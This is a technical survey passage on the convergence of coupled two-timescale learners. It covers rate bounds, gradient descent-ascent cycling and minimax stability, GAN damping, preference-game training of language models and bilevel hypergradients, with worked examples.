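### A kink that slows the slow learner

It can't. Han, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Time Decoupled Convergence in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, include a counterexample, with a proof in the April 2026 revision. With the signs arranged as in the earlier recursions, it is

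uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + αₖ(wₖ − uₖ + noise)
wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + βₖ(|uₖ − wₖ|·sign(wₖ) − wₖ).

The frozen equilibrium is u*(w) = w. If u tracked it perfectly, |u − w| would be zero and w would follow dw/dt = −w, decaying exponentially to zero. But u always fluctuates around w, so |u − w| is positive whichever side u is on, and this pushes w away from zero.

With noise of variance 1 and a small fast step size α, the tracking error has variance of about α/2, so the push, which is the error's average absolute value, is about √(α/π). The slow learner settles where its own pull balances this push, at |w| ≈ √(α/π). Its squared error is therefore about α/3, which shrinks only as fast as α. In simulations of a million updates, Han and colleagues found that the two learners' errors fell at nearly the same rate, even though their step sizes shrank at different rates.

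Han and colleagues also proved that a 1/k rate is possible when the updates are locally linear, meaning that near the solution each update is a linear function plus a remainder of order (distance)^(1+δ), with δ > 0. For ordinary smooth updates δ is 1, and the slow learner then reaches 1/k for any a from 2/3 to 1. The kink in |u − w| violates the condition because its remainder is of the same order as the distance. Replacing |u − w|·sign(w) with a multiple of u − w would restore the 1/k rate without changing the reduced dynamics. Han and colleagues therefore recommend linear or nearly linear updates wherever several choices lead to the same reduced dynamics.

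### Why linear errors cancel and curved ones do not

In June 2026, Sarkar and Aggarwal worked out how the rate depends on the shape of the remainder. They use a simplified model, called a normal form, that keeps only the terms that determine the rate. Let e be the tracking error and v the slow learner's distance from w*. With one number for each, the model is

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ + αₖ(−μeₖ + ξₖ)
vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + βₖ(−b·vₖ + h·eₖ + R(eₖ) + ζₖ).

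Here μ and b are the strengths of the two pulls, and ξ and ζ are noise. The tracking error e enters the slow update through a linear leakage term h·e and a remainder R(e), whose size is at most a constant times |e|^(1+ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1. For example, ρ = 0 for a remainder with a kink, such as |e|, and ρ = 1 for a smooth one, such as e².

With βₖ proportional to 1/k and αₖ to k^(−a), the slow learner's mean-square error is at most a constant times

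k^(−1) + k^(−a(1+ρ)).

The full 1/k rate therefore holds whenever a(1 + ρ) is at least 1.

**The leakage.** A typical tracking error has size √αₖ, so one might expect h·e to limit the slow learner to k^(−a). To see why it doesn't, rearrange the fast update:

μeₖ = ξₖ + (eₖ − eₖ₊₁)/αₖ.

The tracking error is thus fresh noise plus a difference between consecutive errors. The noise averages out at the rate 1/k, as the slow learner's own noise does. When the slow learner adds up the differences, nearly everything cancels, because (e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … leaves only the first and last terms. The changing step sizes make the cancellation imperfect, but the mean square of what remains is about (βₖ/αₖ)²·αₖ = k^(a−2), which is smaller than 1/k.

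The remainder R(e) has typical size αₖ^((1+ρ)/2), and its average need not be zero. For |e| and e², every contribution is positive, so the contributions don't cancel. The slow learner settles where b·v equals the average of R(e), at a distance of about k^(−a(1+ρ)/2). Squaring this distance gives the second term in the bound. The same mechanism biased the constant-step learner with average update −x + x².

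Sarkar and Aggarwal also prove that the second term is unavoidable for this update rule. Their example has Gaussian noise, no leakage and R(e) proportional to |e|^(1+ρ). From update k/2 to k, the push on v changes little and always has the same sign, so the mean of v is at least a constant times k^(−a(1+ρ)/2). Since a mean square can't be smaller than the square of the mean, the mean square of v is at least a constant times k^(−a(1+ρ)). This example is a worst case. Under symmetric noise, a remainder such as e³ averages to zero and doesn't shift the mean of v in this way.

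They describe earlier work as suggesting that one must either assume local linearity or accept the slower rate, which understates the theorem of Han and colleagues. That theorem already gives the same boundary, a(1 + δ) ≥ 1, for remainders with δ up to 1/2 in the slow update, provided that the fast update is smooth. The later work adds the lower bound for every ρ, the wider range of a for smoother remainders, and a way to remove the bias.

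For a = 0.6 and a million updates, ignoring constants, the rates compare as follows.

| Remainder in the slow update | Rate | Mean-square error at k = 10⁶ | Updates needed to reach 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kink, ρ = 0 | k^(−0.6) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| ρ = 0.5 | k^(−0.9) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| Smooth curve, ρ = 1 | k^(−1) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ |

With a kink, the mean-square error is about 250 times larger than 1/k, so the typical distance from the solution is about 16 times larger. The factor of 250 is the timescale ratio τ = αₖ/βₖ, which equals k^(1−a) at these step sizes. Since k^(−a) = τ/k, separation multiplies the mean-square error of a kinked update by τ.

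Raising a to 0.9 reduces the penalty to a factor of 4, but then τ is also only 4 after a million updates. If the pair is stable only when τ is above 10, reaching that threshold would take 10¹⁰ updates, unless the developer starts with a larger ratio.

### Removing the bias with a third timescale

The bias is predictable, so the algorithm can estimate and subtract it. Sarkar and Aggarwal add a running average m of the remainder,

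mₖ₊₁ = mₖ + γₖ(R(eₖ) − mₖ),

and replace R(eₖ) in the slow update with R(eₖ) − mₖ. The step size γₖ = k^(−c) lies between the other two. It has to be smaller than αₖ so that m averages over many fluctuations of e, and larger than βₖ so that m can follow the bias as it shrinks. For a = 0.6 and ρ = 0, c can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Rearranging the update of m gives

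R(eₖ) − mₖ = (mₖ₊₁ − mₖ)/γₖ,

so the corrected push is again a difference between consecutive values, and its sum nearly vanishes. With c = 0.7 in this example, the mean square of what remains is about k^(−1.2). The slow learner then reaches 1/k for every ρ from 0 to 1.

The proof covers the correction only in the normal form, where the algorithm has direct access to R(e). In a general pair, it has access only to the total update g(u, w), and isolating the part due to the tracking error would require u*(w), which is usually unknown. The rate k^(−1) + k^(−a(1+ρ)) still holds for general pairs near a stable solution if the parameters stay close to it and their errors satisfy certain size bounds. To extend the correction to general pairs, Sarkar and Aggarwal suggest either holding w fixed while collecting a batch of fast updates or estimating the reduced dynamics separately.

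A different modification already reaches a 1/k rate for general nonlinear pairs under the strong-pull assumptions. The method in *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2024) keeps a running average of each learner's noisy updates and moves the parameters along these averages, much as momentum does in neural-network training. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to the unmodified updates with a growing timescale ratio.

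### When a single timescale is enough

The unmodified updates can also reach the 1/k rate if both step sizes are proportional to 1/k. Researchers call this a single timescale, even if one step size is always twenty times the other, because τ stays fixed. Chandak proved the 1/k rate for this case, provided τ exceeds a threshold that depends on the system. For a kinked update, the error still grows with τ, but τ no longer grows during the run.

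The most efficient choice for such a pair is therefore a fixed ratio just above the required minimum. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that this ratio depends on functions that are typically unknown, so they choose a growing ratio.

Ordinary one-learner theory gives a 1/k rate at equal step sizes for pairs that need no separation. This holds if the combined update of u and w pulls the pair towards the solution from everywhere, at least in proportion to its distance from the solution. Chandak's example is gradient descent-ascent on a function that curves strongly upwards in the descending learner's parameters and strongly downwards in the ascending learner's.

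### Constant step sizes

With constant step sizes, the error of a coupled pair levels off at a noise floor, as a single learner's does. In Han and colleagues' bound, each update multiplies the effect of the starting point by about 1 − cβ, for some constant c, and the remaining error is mostly proportional to α.

Linearity again determines whether the slow learner's error floor depends on α or on β. In the kinked example with noise of variance 1, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the slow learner's mean-square error levels off at about 0.003, by the estimate above. Replacing |u − w|·sign(w) with u − w lowers this floor to about 0.0004. Raising α to 0.1 increases τ from 10 to 100 and raises the kinked version's floor tenfold, to about 0.03, but barely changes the linear version's. Increasing separation in a kinked pair without raising the floor requires lowering β instead, and the slow learner then needs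 proportionally more updates to cover the same distance.

### Projected schemes

Many algorithms confine the parameters to a permitted set by moving them to the nearest permitted point after each update, a step called projection. Two papers from 2026 give convergence rates for algorithms that use it.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Bai, Doan and Romberg, 2026) studies linear pairs with too many parameters to compute with directly, so each learner may move only within a smaller linear subspace. With constant step sizes and parameters averaged over all T updates, the mean-square error is at most the sum of a statistical term proportional to 1/T and an approximation term. The approximation term does not shrink as T grows, because the true solution may lie outside the subspaces. A poor subspace for one learner also adds to the other's approximation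 error.

Their experiments show both the statistical error, which falls with training, and the approximation error, which remains. In one experiment, the two learners had 20 and 16 parameters, and each learner was confined to 6 dimensions, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.01. Over 5,000 updates, the errors fell and then levelled off near the predicted approximation errors. In another, the learners estimated future rewards in a nine-state problem from three features. The choice of features greatly changed the final error but had little effect on how fast the statistical error fell.

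*Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) analyses nonlinear pairs in which the slow learner is kept inside a region with flat sides, such as a box that limits each parameter. The slow learner also influences which data arrive next, as a policy does. Projection makes the reduced dynamics discontinuous, because a parameter moving towards a wall stops abruptly when it reaches it. Standard proofs need smooth motion, so the paper compares the paths before projection and uses the fact that, over a fixed time, the difference between projected paths is at most a constant multiple of the difference between unprojected ones.

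Their rates hold with probability one and apply to distances, so they must be squared to compare them with the rates above. If the reduced dynamics shrink the slow learner's error by at least a fixed fraction over each block of time, both errors fall as n^(−1/3) after n updates, up to logarithmic factors. Under stronger conditions the rate is n^(−1/2) log n, with αₖ proportional to (log k)/k and βₖ to 1/k, so τ grows only logarithmically. At a million updates, with logarithms included and constants ignored, these rates give about 0.04 and 0.014, a much smaller gap than the exponents alone would give.

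Convergence can be far slower if the pull toward the solution weakens near it. Suppose the slow learner's error J follows dJ/dt = −J². Then J eventually falls like 1/t. With step sizes βₖ = 1/k, n updates advance t by only about log n, so the error falls only like 1/log n. Step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/k advance t further in the same number of updates, and Singh and colleagues obtain a rate of n^(−1/7) for this case, up to a logarithmic factor.

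Their main application is an actor-critic algorithm with a finite number of states and policy parameters confined to a box. It meets the stronger conditions because the best permitted policies lie on one face of the box, the average update pushes the actor firmly against that face, and the critic's target is the same everywhere on it. The critic's error falls like n^(−1/2) log n, and the gap in expected reward between the actor's policy and the best permitted policy falls like (log n)/n.

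## Why do two coupled learners cycle, and when does a learning-rate ratio stop it?

The two-timescale theorem assumes that the fast learner settles whenever the slow one stands still. This can fail in gradient descent-ascent, where w moves down the gradient of a function f(w, u) and u moves up it:

dw/dt = −∂f/∂w, du/dt = τ · ∂f/∂u.

GAN training has this form, with the generator as w and the discriminator as u. So does adversarial training, with the model as w and the attack as u.

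### A game that no ratio settles

The simplest example is f(w, u) = wu, which gives

dw/dt = −u, du/dt = τw.

The matrix has rows (0, −1) and (τ, 0). Its trace is zero and its determinant is τ, so the eigenvalues are ±i√τ. Their real part is zero at every ratio, so the pair circles forever. The quantity τw² + u² stays constant. A larger τ makes the pair circle faster and stretches the circle into an ellipse, but does not bring it closer to the origin.

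With the actual updates, the pair spirals outwards if both learners update simultaneously. The eigenvalues of one update are 1 ± i√(αβ), and their magnitude, √(1 + αβ), is always more than one. The speed of the spiral depends on the product of the step sizes, not on their ratio. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the pair moves about 10% further out on each lap. Raising α to 1 raises τ from 10 to 100 and increases the growth to 37% per lap. If the learners take turns, so that u reacts to the updated w, the pair stays on a closed loop without settling, as long as αβ is below 4.

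This happens because u has no equilibrium u*(w) to track when w is held fixed, however fast u learns. If w is positive, wu rises without limit as u increases, so u climbs forever. If w is negative, u falls forever, and if w = 0, every u gives the same value. When both learn, u adds up the past values of w, so u is at its largest when w falls to zero, and it pushes w below zero. A Lagrange multiplier also enters its objective linearly, which is one reason multipliers oscillate.

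Singh and colleagues point out that convexity in w and concavity in u do not by themselves prevent cycling, since wu has both properties. Very little extra curvature is enough to stop the cycling. Take f = wu + w⁴/4 − u⁴/4 at τ = 1. The added terms have no curvature at the origin, so the eigenvalues there are still ±i, but the squared distance r² from the origin now falls at the rate 2(w⁴ + u⁴), which averages 1.5r⁴ over a lap. The pair spirals in, with r shrinking like 1/√t. Singh and colleagues prove convergence under a condition of this kind, in which the curvature may vanish at the solution but must grow like a power of the distance from it.

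### A game that needs a ratio above two

Now let

f(w, u) = −(a/2)w² + bwu − (c/2)u², with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5.

For fixed w, the fast learner settles at u*(w) = 4w. Substituting this into f gives 3.5w², a bowl with its lowest point at zero, so the reduced dynamics are dw/dt = −7w. The full pair follows

dw/dt = w − 2u, du/dt = τ(2w − 0.5u).

The trace is 1 − 0.5τ and the determinant is 3.5τ, so the origin is stable only if τ is above 2. The same trace and determinant conditions give a general threshold of a/c.

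| τ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour | Largest stable slow step β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 ± 1.85i | Spirals outwards | None |
| 2 | ±2.65i | Circles | None |
| 4 | −0.5 ± 3.71i | Spirals inwards | 0.071 |
| 20 | −4.5 ± 7.05i | Spirals inwards | 0.129 |
| 100 | −8.7 and −40.3 | Settles without circling | 0.050 |

The last column uses a bound from *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020). The updates are stable only if |1 + βλ| < 1, which requires β < 2|Re λ|/|λ|². At τ = 4, the real part is −0.5 and |λ|² is 14, so β must stay below 1/14, or about 0.071. With β = 0.08, the updates spiral out even though solutions of the differential equation still spiral in. Just above τ = 2, the largest stable β is tiny because the damping is weak relative to the rotation. It shrinks again at very large ratios because the fast learner overshoots.

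### Nash points, minimax points and who moves first

Whether the origin of this game counts as a solution depends on the order of play. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by moving alone. The local version requires, for all w and u close to (w*, u*),

f(w*, u) ≤ f(w*, u*) ≤ f(w, u*).

The origin fails this test. With u held at zero, f is −0.5w², and w can lower it by moving in either direction.

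That test assumes u does not respond. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that it does not fit most machine-learning problems, which are sequential. In adversarial training, the first player picks a classifier and the second picks an attack on that classifier. The solution of a sequential game is a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader makes the best choice given that the follower will reply as well as it can. Jin and colleagues define a local version, the local minimax point. For all w and u within a small distance δ of (w*, u*), it requires

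f(w*, u) ≤ f(w*, u*) ≤ max f(w, u′) over all u′ within h(δ) of u*,

where the follower's reach h(δ) must shrink to zero as δ does. The origin of the worked game passes. If w moves to δ and u replies by moving the same distance, f becomes 1.25δ², so w has gained nothing.

There is a test by second derivatives. A point where both gradients vanish is a strict local minimax point if f_uu is negative definite and

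f_ww − f_wu · f_uu⁻¹ · f_uw

is positive definite. In the worked game this expression is −1 + 4/0.5 = 7, the same 7 as in the reduced dynamics. A strict local Nash point must have a positive definite f_ww without help from the other terms, and here f_ww is −1. Every local Nash point is a local minimax point, but not the other way round.

Either kind of point can be missing. Jin and colleagues show that sin(w + u) has no Nash point, local or global. A continuous function on a closed, bounded region always has a global minimax point, but that point may not be stationary for gradient descent-ascent. One of their examples is 0.2wu − cos u, with u restricted to lie between −2π and 2π. The leader's best choice is w = 0, where the follower's best replies are π and −π, but the gradient in w is not zero at either reply. The best reply jumps from one to the other when w crosses zero, and the two-timescale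 theorem rules out such jumps.

The learning rates decide who follows. The fast learner has finished reacting before the slow one has moved much, so it plays the follower. Consider the mirror image of the worked game,

f(w, u) = 0.25w² + 2wu + 0.5u².

Its origin, which solves the game in which u leads and w follows, is stable only if τ is below 1/2, meaning that w is more than twice as fast as u. Swapping the two speeds can therefore make the right solution unstable and a wrong one stable. *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) cites a suggestion that mode collapse in GANs, where a generator produces only a few kinds of output, may occur because training has found a solution to the game with the order of play reversed.

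### What a large enough ratio guarantees

Jin and colleagues also proved that, as the ratio goes to infinity, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the strict local minimax points, except possibly for points where f_uu is degenerate, meaning that f has no curvature along some direction of u. The result assumes very small steps and a twice-differentiable f. At any fixed ratio, some functions have strict local minimax points that are unstable, and some have stable points that solve neither order of play. Strict local Nash points are stable at every ratio.

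Fiez and Ratliff showed that a finite ratio is enough, which makes the result usable in practice, where the ratio can't be infinite. If both gradients vanish at a point, and neither f_uu nor the expression in the second-derivative test is singular there, then the point is stable for every ratio above some finite threshold τ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Their companion theorem covers unwanted points, which are stable at τ = 1 but are not strict local minimax points. Each of these becomes unstable for every ratio above some finite τ₀.

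τ* can be found by tracking the eigenvalues as the learning-rate ratio τ changes. A point can gain or lose stability only when an eigenvalue touches the imaginary axis, and the ratios where this happens are roots of a polynomial in τ. The largest positive root is τ*. In the worked game, the polynomial reduces to the trace, 1 − 0.5τ, so τ* = 2.

One of their examples, with convenient numbers put in, has two parameters on each side:

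f = w₁² + 2w₁u₁ + 0.5u₁² − 0.5w₂² + 2w₂u₂ − u₂².

The pair (w₁, u₁) is stable only for τ below 2, and (w₂, u₂) only for τ above 1/2. At equal speeds, both pairs converge to the origin. Because w leads in one pair and u leads in the other, the origin is not a solution for either order of play. Above τ = 2, the origin is unstable, which is consistent with the theorem.

These results are strong but local. They cover only runs that start close enough to the point, and Fiez and Ratliff note that this region could be arbitrarily small and that limit cycles may exist outside it. Computing τ* also requires second derivatives at a solution one has not yet found.

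Excluding degenerate points may matter more for neural networks, because a network with more parameters than it needs typically has many directions without curvature. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, conclude that gradient algorithms can reach local minimax points in the non-degenerate case but would often fail in general. The function wu is an example of such a failure, since f_uu is zero. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, give another example, −w² + 2wu. Its origin is a local minimax point, but the trace of the dynamics is 2 for every τ, so no learning-rate ratio stabilises it.

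### Cycles away from the solution

Even a stable solution may not attract every run. Resting points that are not optima are usually ruled out with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current function value and the optimal one. A single learner always converges under this condition, but two coupled learners may not. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) constructs a function of two numbers that satisfies the condition for both learners (the two-sided condition) and whose only resting point is a saddle that attracts everything nearby. When the learners move at equal speeds, the flow from a whole region of other starting points circles that saddle forever. The same can happen if f is strongly convex in w. Earlier theorems cited by Mourrat show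 that modified dynamics converge under the two-sided condition if the separation between the learners' speeds is large enough.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) shows how large the learning-rate ratio must be in games where only the fast learner's problem has to satisfy the PŁ condition. Let ℓ bound how quickly the gradients change, let μ be the PŁ constant, and let κ = ℓ/μ. When the ratio is fixed and the step sizes never increase, a ratio of order κ² is both necessary and optimal.

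The necessity proof starts from a game that cycles under equal-speed training, even though the slow learner's reduced objective is a round bowl. Rescaling the fast variable turns this into a game that cycles at ratio τ. The rescaling divides the coupling between the learners by √τ and the fast learner's curvature by τ, so the new game has κ of about √τ. This means that for a given κ there are games that cycle at every ratio up to some multiple of κ², even with exact gradients.

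Ha reports that earlier work found a smaller ratio, of order κ, suffices near a solution if f is strongly concave in u. For κ = 100, ignoring constants, a ratio of order 100 is enough to stay near a solution, while a ratio of order 10,000 guarantees reaching one from anywhere in the wider PŁ class of problems. These are worst-case figures, and a particular game may need a much smaller ratio. Raising the ratio above κ² also means that the slow learner makes less progress per update and that the errors noise in u leaves in w take longer to fade.

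Some games defeat every ratio. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the circling game:

f(w, u) = wu + ε(u²/2 − u⁴/4).

At equal speeds, the squared distance r² from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(u² − u⁴). Over one lap of a circle of radius r, u² averages r²/2 and u⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the average rate is positive for small r and negative for large r. It is zero at r² = 4/3, and runs that start inside or outside approach a loop of radius about 1.15. The game's only resting point is the origin, which is unstable, so the learners keep moving around the loop.

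Changing the learning-rate ratio does not stop the cycling. With ε = 1, these are the equations of the earlier example, in which u keeps jumping between two branches and a larger τ only made the jumps more abrupt. For any positive ε and τ, the equations form a van der Pol oscillator, a standard model from physics with exactly one attracting cycle. The game has no local minimax point. Its global solution is w = 0 with u at 1 or −1, and at both points the gradient pushes w away from 0.

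Hsieh and colleagues proved that the loop also traps a large family of improved algorithms, with probability as close to one as desired, if the run starts near enough to the loop and the shrinking steps are small enough. In another of their examples, the solution is stable, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels noisy runs before they reach the solution. They leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training and don't present them as the main cause of GAN failures.

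### Looking one step ahead

If the trouble is that nothing damps the rotation, one can add damping. The extragradient method does so by taking a trial step, computing the gradients there, and applying them from the original position. For wu the trial step is

w′ = w − βu, u′ = u + αw,

and the real step is

w ← w − βu′ = (1 − αβ)w − βu
u ← u + αw′ = (1 − αβ)u + αw.

Each learner reacts to where the other is about to be, so its update multiplies its own variable by 1 − αβ, which damps the motion. The eigenvalues have size √(1 − αβ + α²β²), which is below one when αβ is between zero and one. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the pair moves about 9% inwards per lap, whereas plain descent-ascent moved it 10% outwards.

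Extragradient needs two gradients per update. The optimistic method gets nearly the same effect with only one new gradient, by moving along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The difference between the current and previous gradients predicts the next change in the gradient, so it replaces the trial step.

Hsieh and colleagues note that with noisy gradients, optimistic and extragradient methods can fail to converge even on bilinear games like wu, unless one also reduces the noise or adjusts the step sizes in particular ways. The friction is proportional to the step size. In their example with the added ε term, at equal speeds, the friction outweighs the outward push at the origin only while the step size is above about ε. A schedule that shrinks the steps eventually takes them below that threshold, and the run ends up on the loop.

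Chae and colleagues combined the look-ahead with a timescale ratio. Their two-timescale extragradient method reaches the origin when f = wu, which two-timescale descent-ascent avoids, and under mild conditions it does not require f_uu to be non-degenerate. In general it finds points that satisfy a necessary condition for being a local minimax point. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that some of these points are not local minimax points, because u does not locally maximise f there.

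### Penalties and the Dirac-GAN

One can also give the fast learner the curvature it lacks. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show how this works on the smallest possible GAN. All the real data sits at the number 0. The generator has one parameter θ and always outputs θ. The discriminator scores a number x as ψx, so its only parameter is its slope ψ. They call this the Dirac-GAN. With the original GAN loss, training near the solution follows

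dθ/dt = −ψ/2, dψ/dt = θ/2,

which is the circling game at half speed. When the generator is off target, the discriminator's slope pushes it back, but the slope keeps growing on the way. It is steepest when the generator arrives at 0 and pushes it out on the other side. Unless θ is exactly 0, a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator, so it has no optimum. Mescheder and colleagues tried two-timescale updates on this problem and found that they did not help.

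This doesn't contradict Heusel and colleagues' convergence result for two-timescale GAN training, because that result assumes an optimal discriminator that varies continuously with the generator. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the Dirac-GAN is the more typical case. Natural images probably occupy a thin, lower-dimensional part of the space of all images. If so, the loss doesn't stop the discriminator from keeping a slope perpendicular to that part.

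A Wasserstein GAN limits the discriminator's slope, so in this example the best ψ is 1 for positive θ and −1 for negative θ. An optimal ψ now exists, but it jumps between these values at the solution, θ = 0, and training with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update still generally fails to converge.

A gradient penalty does work. It subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, and with a timescale ratio included the second equation becomes

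dψ/dt = τ(θ/2 − γψ).

The discriminator now has a frozen equilibrium, ψ*(θ) = θ/(2γ), and the reduced dynamics dθ/dt = −θ/(4γ) are stable. The eigenvalues of the full pair are

−τγ/2 ± ½√(τ²γ² − τ).

The eigenvalues have a negative real part for every positive γ and τ. With γ = 0.1, the distance to the solution decays at the rate 0.05 when τ = 1, 0.5 when τ = 10, and 5 when τ = 100. Raising the ratio τ from 1 to 100 therefore speeds up convergence a hundredfold, although the ratio didn't help without the penalty. The circling also stops at τ = 100. Stopping it at equal speeds (τ = 1) would take a penalty ten times as strong, γ = 1.

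For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared slope of the discriminator on real data. They prove local convergence at small learning rates if the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. Fiez and Ratliff extend this result to every positive timescale ratio. Adding random noise to the data has a similar damping effect in the Dirac-GAN.

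### Averaging

When the objective is wu, the pair circles its solution, so the average of its positions over time approaches the centre. In continuous time du/dt = τw, so the integral of w over any period equals the change in u divided by τ. That change cannot exceed the width of the ellipse, so the average of w over a time T shrinks like 1/T.

With simultaneous constant steps, the ellipse keeps growing and the average eventually diverges with it. The steps have to shrink quickly enough to keep the spiral bounded. Outside convex-concave problems, the average may also not be a solution. Hsieh and colleagues show long-run averages that settle at points where the gradients are not zero. They also prove that blending each new position with the previous one, a common way of smoothing training, amounts to using a smaller step size, so it doesn't fix the problem.

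### A slowly moving reference

A penalty that pulls towards a fixed point has a side effect if that point is not the solution. In the circling game, add a pull of strength s on u towards a fixed value v:

du/dt = τ(w − s(u − v)).

The pair now settles, but at w = −sv instead of w = 0. A weaker pull reduces this bias and also reduces the damping when τ is close to 1.

The way out is to let v follow u slowly. Hu and Simchi-Levi use an anchor of this kind, which in the circling game gives

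dw/dt = −u, du/dt = τ(w − s(u − v)), dv/dt = s(u − v).

For fixed w and v, the fast learner now has a frozen equilibrium at u = v + w/s. Substituting it gives the reduced dynamics

dw/dt = −v − w/s, dv/dt = w,

with trace −1/s and determinant 1, so they are stable. At rest v equals u, the pull is zero, and there is no bias. In continuous time the three variables in fact settle at any positive τ, though separation still speeds them up. With s = 0.5, the slowest part of the error decays at the rate 0.18 when τ = 1 and 0.80 when τ = 10.

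Hu and Simchi-Levi add a check that u is at a maximum. After each gradient step, their algorithm tries a random nearby u and moves there if f is higher by more than a margin that shrinks near a resting point. This requires two function evaluations per update. When a trial fails, the algorithm restarts with a weaker pull and a larger ratio, so nobody has to know the threshold in advance. If no resting point is degenerate in w and u together, and at least one suitable solution exists, the method converges with probability one to a local minimax point where the follower's required reply is at most proportional to the leader's move. This partly answers Chae and colleagues' question of whether any method using only function values and gradients converges to local minimax points and nothing else. The algorithm needs exact gradients and comparisons, which large-scale training does not provide.

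An anchor can also be attached to the slow learner, as in Smoothed-AGDA. In Ha's comparison, to bring the gradient of the reduced objective down to size ε without noise, plain descent-ascent needs a number of updates proportional to κ²/ε², while Smoothed-AGDA needs a number proportional to κ/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Language-model training has its own version of this. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent preferences that go round in a circle, with answer A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a model of the probability P(y beats y′), and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' probabilities for each answer, the first player's winning chance is

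Σ π₁(y) · P(y beats y′) · π₂(y′), summed over all pairs of answers.

This is linear in each of π₁ and π₂ when the other is held fixed. The game therefore has the same structure as wu, and simple learning rules circle in the same way.

The standard remedy is a KL penalty that keeps both players near a reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the game strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other, so it has exactly one equilibrium. However, a fixed reference shifts this equilibrium away from the original game's, just as a fixed v shifted w.

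A slowly moving reference removes the shift. The policy, which is the fast variable, trains against the current reference until it is close to the penalised equilibrium. The reference then moves towards the policy, and the process repeats. If the process settles, the policy and reference are equal, so the penalty has no gradient and the policy is an equilibrium of the original game. Magnetic Preference Optimization, a 2025 method cited in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses this idea to make the final policy converge.

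Convergence of the final policy matters because deploying a time-averaged policy would take an enormous amount of storage and computation, as *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes. The paper analyses an optimistic method that needs no reference policy and proves that the final policy approaches equilibrium exponentially fast if some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. This condition is demanding for a language model, since an answer that loses to all others has probability zero in any equilibrium.

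There is less experimental evidence than theory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, cites a summarisation test in which a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. The test compares two training objectives, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage, if any, came from damping the cycles.

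## Should the slow loop allow for how the fast loop will respond?

Two learners can settle smoothly and still settle in the wrong place. Suppose the fast learner copies the slow one, so that u*(w) = w, and the slow learner has to minimise

F(w, u) = (u − 1)² + 0.1w².

The simplest update moves w down the slope of F while treating u as a constant. Only the second term of F contains w, so dw/dt = −0.2w and w shrinks to zero. The fast learner follows, and both stop at w = u = 0, where the loss is 1. The eigenvalues are −0.2 and −τ, so this point is stable at every timescale ratio. Borkar's theorem applies and correctly predicts convergence to it.

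Substituting u = w into F before differentiating gives a loss of (w − 1)² + 0.1w². Its slope is 2.2w − 2, and its minimum is at w ≈ 0.91, where the loss is about 0.09. A slow learner that treats u as a constant moves away from this point even if it starts there. Each step reduces 0.1w² slightly, but u then follows w and (u − 1)² grows by more, until the loss is eleven times as high. Making u track w faster doesn't help, because the slow learner is stepping in the wrong direction.

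### The missing term

The general form is a bilevel problem: choose w to minimise an outer loss F(w, u*(w)), where u*(w) minimises an inner loss G(w, u). The hypergradient is the full derivative of the outer loss,

F_w + (du*/dw)ᵀ · F_u.

Subscripts mark partial derivatives, all at u = u*(w). The simple update uses only F_w.

To find du*/dw, note that G_u is zero at u*(w) for every w. It therefore stays zero as w changes, which means that G_uw + G_uu · du*/dw = 0. Solving for du*/dw turns the hypergradient into

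F_w − G_wu · G_uu⁻¹ · F_u.

In the example, G can be (u − w)²/2. Then G_uu = 1 and G_wu = −1, and the formula gives 0.2w + 2(u − 1), which is 2.2w − 2 when u = w.

This method, called implicit differentiation, is expensive for neural networks. The matrix of second derivatives G_uu, called the Hessian, has one row and one column per inner parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries. Practical methods never write it out or invert it exactly. Hong and colleagues estimate the inverse from random samples, using a series that for a single number h is

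1/h = c · [1 + (1 − ch) + (1 − ch)² + …].

Each update draws a random whole number p below a cap t, multiplies together p factors of the form (1 − ch), each from fresh data, and scales the product by ct. On average, this equals the sum of the first t terms of the series, which leaves a relative error of (1 − ch)^t. With ch = 0.1, a cap of 44 reduces the bias to 1%.

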